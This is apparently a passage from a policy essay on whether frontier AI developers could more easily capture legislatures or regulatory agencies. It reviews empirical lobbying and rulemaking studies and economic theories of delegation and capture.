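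One explanation is that large interests often oppose each other. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that the resources on each side cancel out in the totals, while a few entrenched groups at the top still affect which policies pass. Hojnacki, Berry and two other political scientists, three of the four from the original team, also qualified the result in an article for Good Authority. They say that business can get what it wants when it is unopposed, or when its opponents cannot fight every battle.

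Interpreting the failure rate also requires knowing what the lobbyists wanted, because a campaign to prevent change succeeds when nothing happens, while a campaign to change policy fails. Where no law limits the risk from frontier models, a developer that opposes one benefits from inertia, and every veto point gives it another chance to stop a bill. A developer that wants Congress to override strict state laws must instead get a bill past every veto point.

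Opponents of a law can lose even with inertia on their side, as OpenAI did over California's SB 53. The case fits Baumgartner's finding that a large budget does not guarantee a win, though the sponsors may have softened the bill before it passed.

### Which channels matter for a technical question

Decisions about AI risk tolerance depend on details, such as definitions of harm and size thresholds, that most legislative offices have no staff to assess. A developer can supply a clear memo and workable draft language, which an aide with a week to prepare and several other subjects to cover will be grateful to have.

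Legislative subsidy combined with thin staff is therefore probably the most important channel for this question. It is also the hardest for outsiders to see. A company can find a legislator who already worries about start-ups or competition with China and offer her a definition that excludes most models, without having to persuade her to accept more deaths.

Academics and safety organizations can also write memos and amendments for legislators, which limits the influence firms gain this way. Hall and Deardorff cite evidence that citizen groups do well in Congress because of their reputation for accuracy. These groups can argue competently about where to set a threshold, but they are at a disadvantage when the argument depends on how an unreleased model behaved in testing, because the developer holds most of that evidence and decides how much to share.

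Connections would matter mainly for reaching the committee that controls the bill. The finding that lobbying firms employ few technical people suggests that former aides arrange the meetings and the developers' own engineers explain the technology. Campaign money probably matters less for the leading developers than for smaller firms, since committees already invite the leading developers' chief executives to testify. It could still matter if legislators fear that a company will fund their opponents.

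Researchers could test part of this for AI by using Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's method to compare developers' draft language with the text of bills. This would identify clauses that legislators copied, but finding clauses they removed at a company's request would also require comparing successive drafts of each bill.

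## How do firms gain influence over agencies?

Lobbying continues after a law passes. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* cites an estimate that about half of the lobbying spending that American companies and groups report goes toward influencing how agencies carry out laws. If Congress let an agency decide how much risk from frontier AI to tolerate, developers could try to change the agency's rules at any point from the first draft to the settlement of a lawsuit. They could also hire its staff. Much of the best evidence on these forms of influence comes from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which keeps detailed files on its dealings with industry.

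### Contact before publication

Agencies try to settle the hard questions before they publish a proposed rule, because they may have to hold a second round of comments if the final rule departs too far from the proposal. This gives staff reason to consult the companies they regulate, whose employees usually know the most about their factories' equipment. The agency does not have to record these early conversations.

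*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examines this stage for 90 EPA rules, issued from 1994 to 2009, that limit toxic air pollution from sources such as coke ovens and boat factories. The EPA voluntarily logged many of its early contacts, and law students sorted them by date, type and affiliation.

| Average for each rule | Industry | Public-interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
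| Comments on the proposal | 35 | 2.4 |
| Share of rules on which they commented | 100% | 48% |

Based on these averages, industry had about 120 informal contacts with the EPA for every one by a public-interest group. The article gives a ratio of 170 or more, which doesn't match its averages. Formal requests for information produced another 86 written communications between the EPA and industry for each rule.

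These figures measure contact, and influence is harder to establish. Companies often got involved before the EPA had written a draft, so nobody knows what the agency would have proposed without them. Some of the contact was unavoidable, because the Clean Air Act required the EPA to base its limits on the best-performing plants, and it had to learn how those plants worked. In an interview by Cary Coglianese, quoted by Wagner and colleagues, one official said the agency would otherwise write ridiculous rules "because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating".

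Companies can draft regulations themselves. A corporate official described leading a nine-month effort to write a 300-page draft regulation, with supporting data, and giving it to the EPA before the agency had really started work on the rule. The official thought this had "a tremendous impact". An agency that starts from a company's draft has to find a reason to remove each clause it dislikes, and it may not notice what the draft leaves out.

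Wagner and colleagues chose the EPA partly because it has a reputation for resisting gifts, cozy relationships and the lure of industry jobs. They therefore think any tilt toward industry probably comes from the procedure, not from weak staff.

### Comments on the proposal

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) is the best-known evidence that the comment process favours business. It analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and found that only business commenters influenced the content of final rules. They had more influence when they supplied a larger share of the comments.

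The air-toxics rules show a similar pattern. Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues on each rule, and the EPA made changes in response to 13 of them. Of the changes, 83% weakened the rule, usually by dropping a requirement. Rules with more industry comments also had more weakening changes (a correlation of 0.56).

Wagner and colleagues could not reliably separate large changes from small ones, and their student coders often disagreed about some categories. The researchers also consider whether the EPA proposed more than it meant to keep because it expected pressure from industry. If it did, some of the weakening did not harm the public.

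Other studies find that comments have much less influence. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text, according to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks agencies do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. In the Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, Stuart Shapiro of Rutgers University studied rules that attracted a lot of public attention. Requests to clarify wording led to changes more than half the time, but requests to change the policy succeeded significantly less often.

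In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) used a language model to help identify 12,243 individual obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, in 29 EPA proposals and match comments to them. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the others. Within the same rulemaking, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned.

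These results are evidence against the idea that comments drive rules, but they are less informative about whether industry does. A company that had already influenced the draft would want the text left unchanged, and Love's method would count its supportive comment as having no effect. The EPA may have revised the obligations that no comment mentioned because it reconsidered them or because someone raised them in private. Studies that start with the published proposal can't distinguish between these explanations.

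### Too much information

Wendy Wagner, who also led the air-toxics study, described a subtler use of comments in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). She uses "information capture" to mean that a company gains control over a regulatory decision by supplying so much complex information that the regulator can't see what matters. Withholding information can have the same effect.

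American administrative law encourages groups to file overlong comments. A group that doesn't raise an objection in detail before the deadline generally loses the right to sue over it, so lawyers raise every objection they can think of.

Reading all of it is a heavier burden for public-interest groups than for companies. If a proposed rule and its supporting material run to 3,000 pages, a careful analyst who reads 30 pages an hour needs 100 hours before she can start writing a comment. A company whose main product depends on the rule can easily spare that time. An environmental group that follows 40 such rules would need 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work. This probably helps explain why public-interest groups commented on fewer than half of the air-toxics rules.

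The material has to be technical to have this effect. According to *Public Pressure*, most public comments in federal rulemaking come from organized campaigns, but earlier research cited by Tran and colleagues found that mass campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules. They also cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Businesses do not always supply the most evidence. In comments on AI policy, they cited fewer sources than universities or civil society groups.

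Agencies also use complexity for their own ends. In the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), the political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter explains that agencies write longer and less readable proposals when interest groups are watching closely and a court challenge is likely. Her finding suggests that agencies don't passively accept whatever industry sends. But a proposal complex enough to wear down a trade association's lawyers will also be too complex for a small charity to contest.

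### Allies who seem independent

An official who hears the same argument from a company and a charity has some reason to believe it, since the two normally want different things. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) tested whether corporate donations undermine this inference by linking grants from companies' charitable foundations to comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016.

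Shortly after a company gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments were also more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. When a company's recent grantees had commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was more similar to the company's comments.

A company's foundation may fund a charity that already shares its view but could not otherwise afford to comment, much as lobbyists help legislators who already agree with them. Even if the grant doesn't change the charity's opinion, the agency is misled if it counts the charity as an independent voice, and it often has no easy way to find out about the grant.

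Maraam Dwidar's work on coalitions shows why such allies would be worth having. She studied about 350 rules from about 90 agencies between 2005 and 2015, and measured a coalition's influence by how much of the wording in its comment reappeared in the final rule. Coalitions that brought together different types of organization, such as a company and a civil liberties group, had significantly more influence. Coalitions that included business, had more money or were bipartisan did not have more influence.

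Dwidar finds this reassuring, because agencies seem to favour proposals with broad support over proposals with rich backers. That is a fair reading if the broad support is real, but agencies that reward diverse coalitions also give companies a reason to pay diverse groups to join theirs.

### The White House and the courts

Lobbyists can try again to change a major rule when the White House reviews it. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public-interest groups did.

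The advocacy group Center for Effective Government described an attempt to influence air-toxics standards. A trade association for paper and wood companies gave White House reviewers three papers arguing for "risk-based exemptions" from the standards. The law firm that drafted the papers had previously employed the EPA's air-pollution chief. One proposal was a cutoff below which the rule would not apply. Such a cutoff allows more risk without changing the main standard, as a size threshold can in an AI law.

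Once a rule is final, companies can still influence it by suing the agency and settling in confidential talks. One trade association's lawyer told Coglianese that members of his field file some suits just to renegotiate the rule with the agency. Of the petitions against the EPA in the main federal appeals court for such cases between 1979 and 1990, the parties dropped nearly half before a hearing.

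Fewer groups take part in litigation than in commenting. On a rule about wood preservatives, 267 individuals and groups filed comments but only three groups went to court. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had won changes through their comments but stayed out of the litigation, which undercut those changes. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* found that courts had reviewed only 8% of the 90 air-toxics rules.

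An agency can also relax a rule with little public involvement. E&E News' *Records show industry sway on toxic emissions rollback* concerns a rule that required makers of coke, a fuel distilled from coal, to track a cancer-causing pollutant around their plants. According to a summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists, internal documents showed that the EPA, under the second Trump administration, accepted the companies' help in justifying a delay of up to two years. The agency may have had sound reasons for the delay, but the public had no chance to contest them. Narrow exceptions in American law also let agencies skip notice and comment. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) describes agencies skipping it, sometimes to the benefit of the companies they regulate.

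### The people inside the agency

Officials often leave for the industry they oversaw. Economists have found that this revolving door can make them lenient or strict. Officials may be lenient to please a future employer, or strict because a reputation for competence could get them a better job.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied examiners at the US patent office, who decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were more lenient toward other prospective employers. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. The extra patents tended to be of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them, so the examiners were probably not just recognizing good applicants.

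deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. They followed the careers of 336 of its lawyers across 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the commission tended to have been tougher in their cases. A small subset did show some signs of leniency.

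Differences between the jobs may explain the results. A patent examiner judges one firm's application with little outside attention, and an extra approval is unlikely to embarrass anyone. A commission lawyer shows her skill by winning public lawsuits, and defence law firms want people who know how the commission wins. So the effect of the revolving door probably depends on whether the future employer values the official's past favours or her skill.

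Some officials may favor industry even when they aren't hoping for a job there. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the legal scholar James Kwak called this cultural capture and argued that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. One EPA official said of a trade association that had sued the agency over a rule he worked on, "It was literally a pleasure working with those people".

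Cultural capture is very hard to test for, because a regulator who agrees with industry because she admires its engineers behaves just like one whom the engineers have persuaded with good arguments. Carpenter and Moss's standard also requires that the industry intended the change, and a company whose staff are merely clever and friendly may not have intended it.

### When dependence becomes influence

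Any agency that regulates a technical industry depends on it for facts, and this problem looks especially hard in AI. The EPA could check one company's claim about what was feasible against results from many competing plants. A frontier AI agency would have only a handful of developers to compare, and the most important evidence might concern an unreleased model that a single company holds. Information about AI also goes out of date faster. E&E News notes that the coke industry's rules were almost two decades old when the EPA proposed to update them in 2023. An AI agency would have to ask the companies for new facts several times a year, and it would need staff whom the same companies want to hire.

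A company that supplies an agency with information gains influence mainly when the agency can't check that information. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed 300 times to help with a cyberattack. The agency can repeat the trials if it has access to the model, enough computing power and its own testers. Otherwise, it has to accept the report on trust or reject it without evidence of its own.

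A company gains this influence only if it is also free to stop cooperating. When access is voluntary, a tester who asks awkward questions risks losing it, whereas she risks only an argument if the law compels developers to hand over test results. Her superiors may also prefer a polite report to losing access and having no report. Patent examiners don't face this risk, since applicants must come to them, yet they were still lenient toward future employers. Legal powers therefore don't remove the problem of staff who want jobs in industry.

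An agency's dependence on a company does less harm on questions where the company wants what the public wants. A developer has its own reasons to prevent the theft of its model, so an agency can rely fairly safely on its engineers' advice about securing the servers. But the agency needs a second opinion when those engineers advise on whether a competitor's release justifies skipping a month of tests.

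Firms also gain influence when others pay less attention to an agency's rules. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Susan Webb Yackee, 2006), a study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments, found that attention from Congress constrained interest groups' influence, while attention from the president did not. Competing developers might also provide some scrutiny. One company's engineers could tell an agency that another's safety test was too easy, and they would have a commercial reason to do so. They would have much less reason to object to a general standard that was too lax for all developers.

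## What do theories of delegation predict about which is easier to capture?

Researchers have mostly studied lobbying in one venue at a time, so their results don't show whether a company would find it easier to influence a legislature or an agency. Theorists have instead reasoned from what legislators and officials want and what a company can offer them. Their conclusions conflict, partly because a company that wants to change a policy faces a different problem from one that wants to keep it.

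### Legislators as the source of favors

In Stigler's theory, the agency hardly matters. Politicians supply regulation to an industry in return for votes and money, and an agency that favors the industry is delivering what they promised. Stigler built on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small groups with large stakes organize more readily than large groups with small ones. Suppose a safety rule would each year cost five developers $50 million apiece and spare 300 million people an expected harm worth $1 apiece. Its benefits of $300 million would exceed its costs of $250 million. But each developer would save $50 million a year by defeating the rule, while each member of the public would gain only $1 a year by defending it.

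The economist Sam Peltzman revised the theory in 1976 so that officials balance competing interests instead of always siding with business. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, attribute the revision to the regulatory experience of the 1970s and the rise of some powerful consumer groups. Under Peltzman's version, a politician would give developers part of what they wanted, and less if voters organized against them.

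In the late 1980s, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast explained how a winning coalition in Congress could preserve its bargain after the coalition broke up by setting an agency's procedures, including whom it must consult and who bears the burden of proof. A law that made an AI agency prove a model unsafe before restricting it would favor developers for years, whoever ran the agency. Observers might then accuse the agency of capture, even though developers had won their advantage earlier, in Congress. Safety groups could also secure procedures that favored them if they had the votes.

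Scholars disagree about how well legislators can control agencies through procedures, as Alesina and Tabellini (2004) note in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* Some think procedures give legislators real control, at least up to a point. But Carpenter, in his history of American agencies, found that many gained wide latitude to make policy themselves.

### Legislators whom nobody is watching

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw defended delegation in 1985, partly because voters elect a president who directs many of the agencies, so delegated policy can respond to a national election. *A Public Choice Case for the Administrative State* (Cross and Spence, 2000) also defended delegation, using economic reasoning, although most writers who reason that way distrust agencies. Cross and Spence judged policy against what the median voter would choose if she had the time and information to study the question.

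*A Public Choice Progressivism, Continued* (Spence 2002) explains the weakness of legislatures using an imaginary legislature of seven members, each of whom shares the preferences of her typical constituent. To apply the model to AI, suppose that the first member would tolerate a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of disaster, the second 2 in 10,000, and so on up to 7 in 10,000. If all of them fear their voters, the legislature settles on 4 in 10,000, because a majority prefers it to any other level.

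If the member who wants 3 holds a safe seat, or her voters will never hear about the bill, she can vote for 7 to please developers, who may help her next campaign. She can also trade her vote to a colleague who wants 7, in return for support on something her constituents care about. The seven votes then become 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 7, and the outcome moves to 5. If the member who wants 2 also votes for 7, it moves to 6. Developers would gain nothing by winning over only the member who wants 5, because the middle vote would still be 4.

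Spence doesn't regard every such trade as a betrayal, since most legislators would accept losing on an issue their voters barely notice to win on one they care about. He argues that elections constrain legislators only on votes that could lose them their seats. He thinks agency officials, who know more and never run for office, will often stay closer to what informed voters would want.

This argument is incomplete because officials face no electoral risk on any issue. They don't need campaign money, but they may want a job with a developer, and patent examiners have been lenient toward firms that later hired them, which shows that job prospects can affect decisions. Officials' better information also helps the public less if it comes mainly from developers.

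### Delegation as a hiding place

The legal scholar David Schoenbrod took the opposite view in *Power Without Responsibility: How Congress Abuses the People through Delegation* (1993). *A Theory of Legislative Delegation* (Aranson, Gellhorn and Robinson, 1982) had already described two ways legislators could use an agency to benefit private interests, drawing on the political scientist Morris Fiorina.

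One reason legislators delegate is to shift blame. A well-organized industry that gains from an agency's rules knows which legislators helped it. The voters who pay for the rules are less informed, so they blame the agency, and legislators can join them in attacking it. Fiorina therefore thought that widespread support in Congress for a new agency should make people suspicious about who would benefit.

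The other is to create what Aranson and colleagues call a lottery. Imagine one senator who wants a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the yearly risk from frontier AI and another who wants 1 in 100. Neither can pass her number, but both may vote for a law telling an agency to prevent "unreasonable risk", each hoping the agency will choose her number. This requires legislators who would rather gamble than accept a compromise of the same average value, whereas economists usually assume people prefer the certain option. Aranson and colleagues reply that people with intense preferences often do gamble, and tend to be active when Congress first writes regulatory laws.

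They also quote the legal scholar Henry Manne, who said of car safety rules that repealing a statute costs much more than getting a committee chairman to press a member of an agency's staff for an obscure exemption. The staff member can grant it informally, with "hardly any record at all". An AI agency might likewise exempt a class of models without anyone outside noticing. But in Manne's example a legislator asks for the favor, so it is weak evidence that agencies are easier to capture than Congress.

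Aranson and colleagues wanted courts to revive the nondelegation doctrine, the principle that Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to someone else. Legislators would then have to decide for themselves how much AI risk to accept, and answer for that decision. But they could fail to agree, which would suit any developer that wanted no rule. A statute can also hide favors, because the public seldom learns who asked for a clause.

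### Campaign money, bribes and jobs

Alesina and Tabellini compare what an interest group can offer politicians and officials. In their model, politicians want to win the next election, while officials want to look competent because a good reputation brings promotion or a better job outside government. An interest group can legally donate to a politician's campaign, which lets her win with a worse record. It can influence an official only by bribing her, and she pays a fine if caught.

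Suppose each unit of effort that a politician puts into an interest group's cause is worth 1 + γ to the group. Let H′ measure how far an extra dollar of campaign money lowers the standard that voters set for reelecting her. If H′ is below 1/(1 + γ) from the first dollar, the group gives nothing and she serves the voters. If H′ is still above that cutoff at the amount the group would choose to give, and the favor is worth the money, she works only for the group. Raising γ from 1 to 9 makes the group's stake five times as large and lowers the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.1, so the group can capture a politician with money that is only a fifth as effective.

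Alesina and Tabellini conclude that where courts deter bribery, politicians are easier to capture than officials. Where courts are weak, a group can bribe either, and officials lose this advantage. Alesina and Tabellini suggest leaving decisions to officials when small, powerful interests have very high stakes, as in the regulation of public utilities. Frontier AI developers would fit that description.

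The conclusion depends on a company having no legal way to reward an official. Alesina and Tabellini admit in a footnote that an industry can offer technical experts lucrative jobs after they leave government, which may make them easier to capture than politicians. If such offers were as cheap and effective as campaign money, the model would give no reason to prefer an agency. The evidence that campaign money influences politicians is also weaker than the model requires, since Ansolabehere and colleagues found little link between contributions and votes in Congress.

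Two later articles refine the advice. Alesina and Tabellini (2007) favor officials for technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort. Alesina and Tabellini (2008) also favor officials where vested interests have large stakes, but prefer politicians where nobody is sure what the public wants. Deciding how much AI risk to accept involves both technical work, such as estimating how likely a model is to help an attacker, and a judgment about how many expected deaths to accept, on which the public's wishes are uncertain.

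The 2004 paper separately predicts that politicians will keep tasks that attract contributions and delegate tasks that might fail in public. Setting the tolerance for AI risk could bring politicians large donations now and blame after a catastrophe. A legislator who wanted the money without the blame could let an agency set the limit and then offer to help companies get exemptions from it.

### What an agency can hide

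Laffont and Tirole model a different danger, that an agency may withhold its findings from Congress. A company knows whether its costs are low or high, but Congress doesn't and may overpay a low-cost company that claims to have high costs. The agency investigates and sometimes learns the truth, but the company can reward agency officials for reporting that they found nothing.

Suppose a company would lose $100 million if officials reported the truth, and it must spend $2 to give them a benefit they value at $1, because bribes are risky and indirect favors are wasteful. The company can then offer them benefits they value at up to $50 million. Congress can prevent the deal by paying officials at least that much extra for reporting the truth, or by reducing the company's gain from secrecy. In the model, Congress does some of each. It reduces the gain by giving a company that claims high costs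 a weaker incentive to cut them, which makes production less efficient.

The same reasoning applies to AI testing. If one test result decides whether a developer can release a model worth billions, the developer has much to gain from a tester who keeps quiet about a bad result. It has less to gain if a bad result only limits who may use the model.

An interest group in this model gains power only if it benefits from hidden information. Consumers who want high output don't benefit, because Congress orders more production when it knows the truth. Environmental groups can, because an uninformed Congress orders less production, and so less pollution. Strengthening those groups can therefore raise the company's profit, and Laffont and Tirole call the company and the environmental groups "objective accomplices".

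However, we can't use the model to judge whether agencies are easier to capture than legislatures, because it assumes that Congress serves the public. Laffont and Tirole call this assumption "clearly an oversimplification". *Politicians, Interest Groups, and Regulators* (Spiller, 1990) treats a regulator as serving both Congress and the industry. Congress may even have reason to tolerate this, since officials who expect a well-paid industry job later may accept a lower salary now.

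### Where a lobbyist would go

A company can also choose whether to lobby the legislature or an agency. Boehmke, Gailmard and Patty (2005), in *Whose Ear (or Arm) to Bend?*, model that choice and show that legislators can learn from it. In their example, the lobbyist and the agency know how large a policy change the circumstances call for, while legislators can find out only by holding hearings. The change should be small 80% of the time and large 20%. The agency always makes a small change. Legislators who have held hearings make a change slightly smaller than the lobbyist would like.

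The lobbyist therefore takes small matters to the agency, which gives it exactly what it wants, and large ones to the legislature, which comes closer to what it wants than the agency would. Legislators can infer from a visit that the matter is large. In the example, hearings cost 2 and leaving a large matter alone causes an average loss of 3.24, so they hold hearings. Without an agency, the lobbyist would bring them everything. The average loss from doing nothing would then be 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 3.24 ≈ 1.3, less than the cost of hearings, so legislators would never investigate. Their average loss with the agency is about 0.4. An agency can therefore make a legislature better informed.

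Boehmke and colleagues stress that a lobbyist who gets the desired result from hearings has not necessarily captured anyone, because the lobbyist asked for hearings only when expecting legislators to agree. This makes success rates hard to compare across venues. If AI developers took minor testing questions to an agency and asked Congress to override state laws, they might win more often at the agency because they asked it for less. The model also assumes that lobbying both venues amounts to lobbying the legislature, but companies often lobby an agency and Congress together.

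### Changing a policy and blocking one

A simple calculation explains much of the disagreement between these theories. Suppose a bill must pass five veto points: a House committee, the full House, a Senate committee, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Leaving the courts aside, an agency rule must pass two: the agency's leadership and White House review. The chances below are invented.

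A developer has to win at every point to get a change through, but at only one to stop it. If its chance of winning is 0.6 at each point, it gets a change through the five points in Congress 7.8% of the time (0.6⁵) and through the two in the agency 36% of the time (0.6²). If its chance of stopping a change is 0.3 at each point, it blocks 83% of unwanted bills (1 − 0.7⁵) and 51% of unwanted agency rules (1 − 0.7²).

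A company can stall a legislature more easily than an agency, but it can change an agency's rules more easily than a statute. Which of these helps it depends on the default, the policy that applies if nobody acts. If no law limits the risk from frontier AI and developers want to keep it that way, they are better off when only Congress can act. If a strict limit already exists, they would prefer that an agency had set it, because they could loosen it in two steps instead of five. Aranson and colleagues and Spence can both be right, since the quiet exemption that Manne described changes an existing rule, while inattentive legislators can also leave a harmful default in place.

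A victory in Congress also lasts longer, because opponents have to win at all five points to reverse it. Having more veto points makes a small advantage at each one matter more. Suppose that every year whichever side dislikes the current policy tries to replace it, and that developers have a 60% chance of winning at each point and safety groups have a 50% chance. In Congress, developers would succeed in 7.8% of their attempts and safety groups in 3.1%, so over many years the policy would favor developers about 71% of the time. At the agency, the success rates would be 36% and 25%, and the policy would favor developers about 59% of the time.

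These figures assume that veto points are independent, but real ones seldom are. One party may control both chambers and the White House, and a scandal that turns one committee against a company will probably turn the next one too. Suppose a developer has a 0.9 chance of winning each point when the political mood is friendly and a 0.3 chance when it is hostile, and the two moods are equally common. Its average chance is still 0.6. Suppose also that its chance of blocking at each point is 0.5 in a friendly mood and 0.1 in a hostile one, which averages 0.3.

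| How far the veto points move together | Wins a change in Congress | Wins a change at the agency | Blocks a change in Congress | Blocks a change at the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8% | 36% | 83% | 51% |
| Partly linked | 30% | 45% | 69% | 47% |
| Fully linked | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |

The number of points matters less when their outcomes are more closely correlated. If the outcomes are always the same, the venues are equally easy to influence. But a victory in the House can also alert opponents, who then fight harder in the Senate, making a bill even harder to pass than the first row suggests.

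The two venues can also affect each other. Hall and Miler surveyed lobbyists who had worked on the EPA's revision of its air quality standards and found that both public and private interests had used sympathetic legislators to intervene with the agency. The private groups did better, and their campaign contributions did not explain why. Laffont and Tirole allow for such ties when they suggest that the "agency" in their model could stand for an alliance between a regulator and the congressional committee that oversees it.

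## Do legislators or bureaucrats respond more to organized business?

Researchers can test some of these predictions by tracking the same companies and campaign groups in both legislatures and agencies. A developer is present when its lobbyists contact a senator's office or an agency, has access when someone with a say in the decision agrees to meet them, and has influence when the policy ends up closer to its wishes than it otherwise would have. None of these guarantees the others. For example, a developer may contact an agency every week because the agency keeps turning it down.

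### Who lobbies in Washington

*Business as usual* (Boehmke, Gailmard and Patty, 2013) compares federal and state lobbying registrations for legislatures and agencies. The vast majority of groups lobbied the legislature, and a large proportion also lobbied agencies. Business groups dominated agency lobbying at least as much as legislative lobbying. Policy areas where many groups lobbied the legislature also tended to have many groups lobbying agencies.

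This suggests that if a decision is handed to an agency to free it from business lobbyists, the same lobbyists will probably follow it there. But registrations show only that a group lobbied, not how hard or whether anyone listened.

*Lobbying venue selection under separation of powers and resource constraints* (Gause and Lorenz, 2024) uses 541,987 federal lobbying disclosure reports filed from 2008 to 2016 on behalf of 31,615 clients. It splits them into 1,099,597 entries, each covering one broad issue, such as health care or defence, on which a lobbying firm or an organization's own lobbyists worked for one client in one quarter. Congress appeared in 76% of entries and the executive branch, which includes the White House as well as the agencies, in 40%. Both appeared in 16%.

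These shares probably understate agency lobbying. The government enforces the disclosure law weakly, and Gause and Lorenz cite an estimate that unregistered lobbyists are about as numerous as registered ones and less likely to focus on Congress. If unregistered lobbyists added as many entries as registered ones, and 60% of the added entries involved the executive branch, that branch's overall share would rise from 40% to 50%.

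Lowry and Volkova (2025) report in *Corporate Lobbying of Bureaucrats* that 80% of the 500 largest American firms that lobby Congress also lobby executive agencies. This is consistent with Gause and Lorenz's 16%, which counts single issues in single quarters. A company that lobbies Congress about tax in the spring and an agency about safety in the autumn lobbies both, but neither of its entries lists both.

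Lowry and Volkova find two motives for lobbying agencies. Firms lobby an agency more when it issues more rules relevant to their business, which suggests an exchange of information. They also lobby agencies more when those agencies open investigations into them or grant special exemptions, which suggests they want favors. A frontier developer would have both motives if one agency wrote the testing rules and also decided which models to exempt.

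Gause and Lorenz did not separate business from citizen groups. They measured resources by the number of lobbyists assigned to an issue, and found that an increase of two standard deviations, roughly the difference between a low number and a high one, raised the chance of lobbying both branches by more than 30 percentage points. Hired lobbying firms were over 20 points more likely than organizations that lobbied for themselves to approach only Congress. The other estimates, shown below, are much smaller.

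| What changes | Congress only | Executive branch only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different parties control the House and Senate | −2.3 points | +1.3 | +1.0 |
| The group's views become closer to the president's than to those of Congress | −5.5 | +3.4 | +2.1 |
| Congress holds many more hearings on the issue (groups with the most lobbyists) | −5.8 | about 0 | +5.8 |
| The public cares much more about the issue (groups with the fewest lobbyists) | −4.2 | +3.6 | no clear change |
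| The public cares much more about the issue (groups with the most lobbyists) | +3.5 | about 0 | −3.5 |

Groups shift their lobbying toward whichever branch their allies control, but only slightly. The result for hearings is more surprising, because well-staffed groups respond to activity in Congress by also lobbying the executive branch. Gause and Lorenz suggest that lobbyists report what they see in one branch to the other, hoping the second will step in. A burst of hearings on frontier AI might therefore lead developers to lobby the agencies as well.

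They also report that lobbying one branch makes lobbying the other much less likely after accounting for resources. Much of this is probably an artefact of dropping reports that named no venue, since any remaining report that leaves out Congress must name the executive branch. The finding about resources is more convincing and agrees with earlier work.

A group that can afford to lobby both venues has more chances to win, even if neither venue favors it. Suppose a developer and a charity each have a 20% chance of changing a policy whenever they lobby a venue that could change it. The charity can afford to lobby only one, so it succeeds 20% of the time. The developer lobbies both and succeeds at least once 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²). Gause and Lorenz make a similar point about groups that can afford to lobby on more issues, which "need not win with greater probability to win with greater frequency".

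Researchers disagree about whether poorer groups prefer to lobby agencies. *The Choice of Institutional Venues by Interest Groups* assumes that lobbying an agency returns less for its cost than lobbying Congress, so only groups with considerable resources can afford to concentrate on agencies. It therefore predicts that business groups will lobby agencies more than citizen groups do. But Gause and Lorenz cite work by Hye Young You in which richer groups lobbied for changes to the law, while poorer ones waited and lobbied over how agencies carried it out. Trade associations may explain part of this pattern. A change to the law can benefit a whole industry, so small firms may leave the lobbying to large ones and later ask the agency for something that only they need.

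### Who lobbies in Brussels

According to Cirone (2011), in *Interests in the Supranational*, the European Union is a useful place to study venue choice because campaign money plays no part in lobbying there. Lobbyists compete mainly by supplying information. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the sole right to propose laws. About 95% of laws need approval from both the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Regulatory agencies then settle many details the laws leave open.

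Commission officials want technical knowledge to draft proposals, while members of Parliament want to know what voters will support. This suggests that business would lobby the Commission and campaign groups would lobby Parliament. In a draft paper, Cirone tested this prediction on 4,316 registered groups and found mixed support both for it and for the idea that richer groups lobby more widely.

In *Shop till you drop?*, Pakull, Marshall and Bernhagen (2020) asked 734 European interest groups how often they sought access to each institution. Business groups sought access to the Commission no more often than other groups. They put more effort into the rapporteurs, the members who steer bills through Parliament, while other groups also spent time on ordinary members. Business groups kept lobbying after a law had passed, when the regulatory agencies took over.

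The Commission works hard to bring in groups that would otherwise stay away, running open consultations online and paying some of the groups that take part. In 2017 it gave the European Consumer Organisation an operating grant of €1.4 million and about €1 million for projects, which together made up half of the organization's budget. An agency that regulated frontier AI could pay independent experts to examine developers' claims, though it would then be choosing its own critics.

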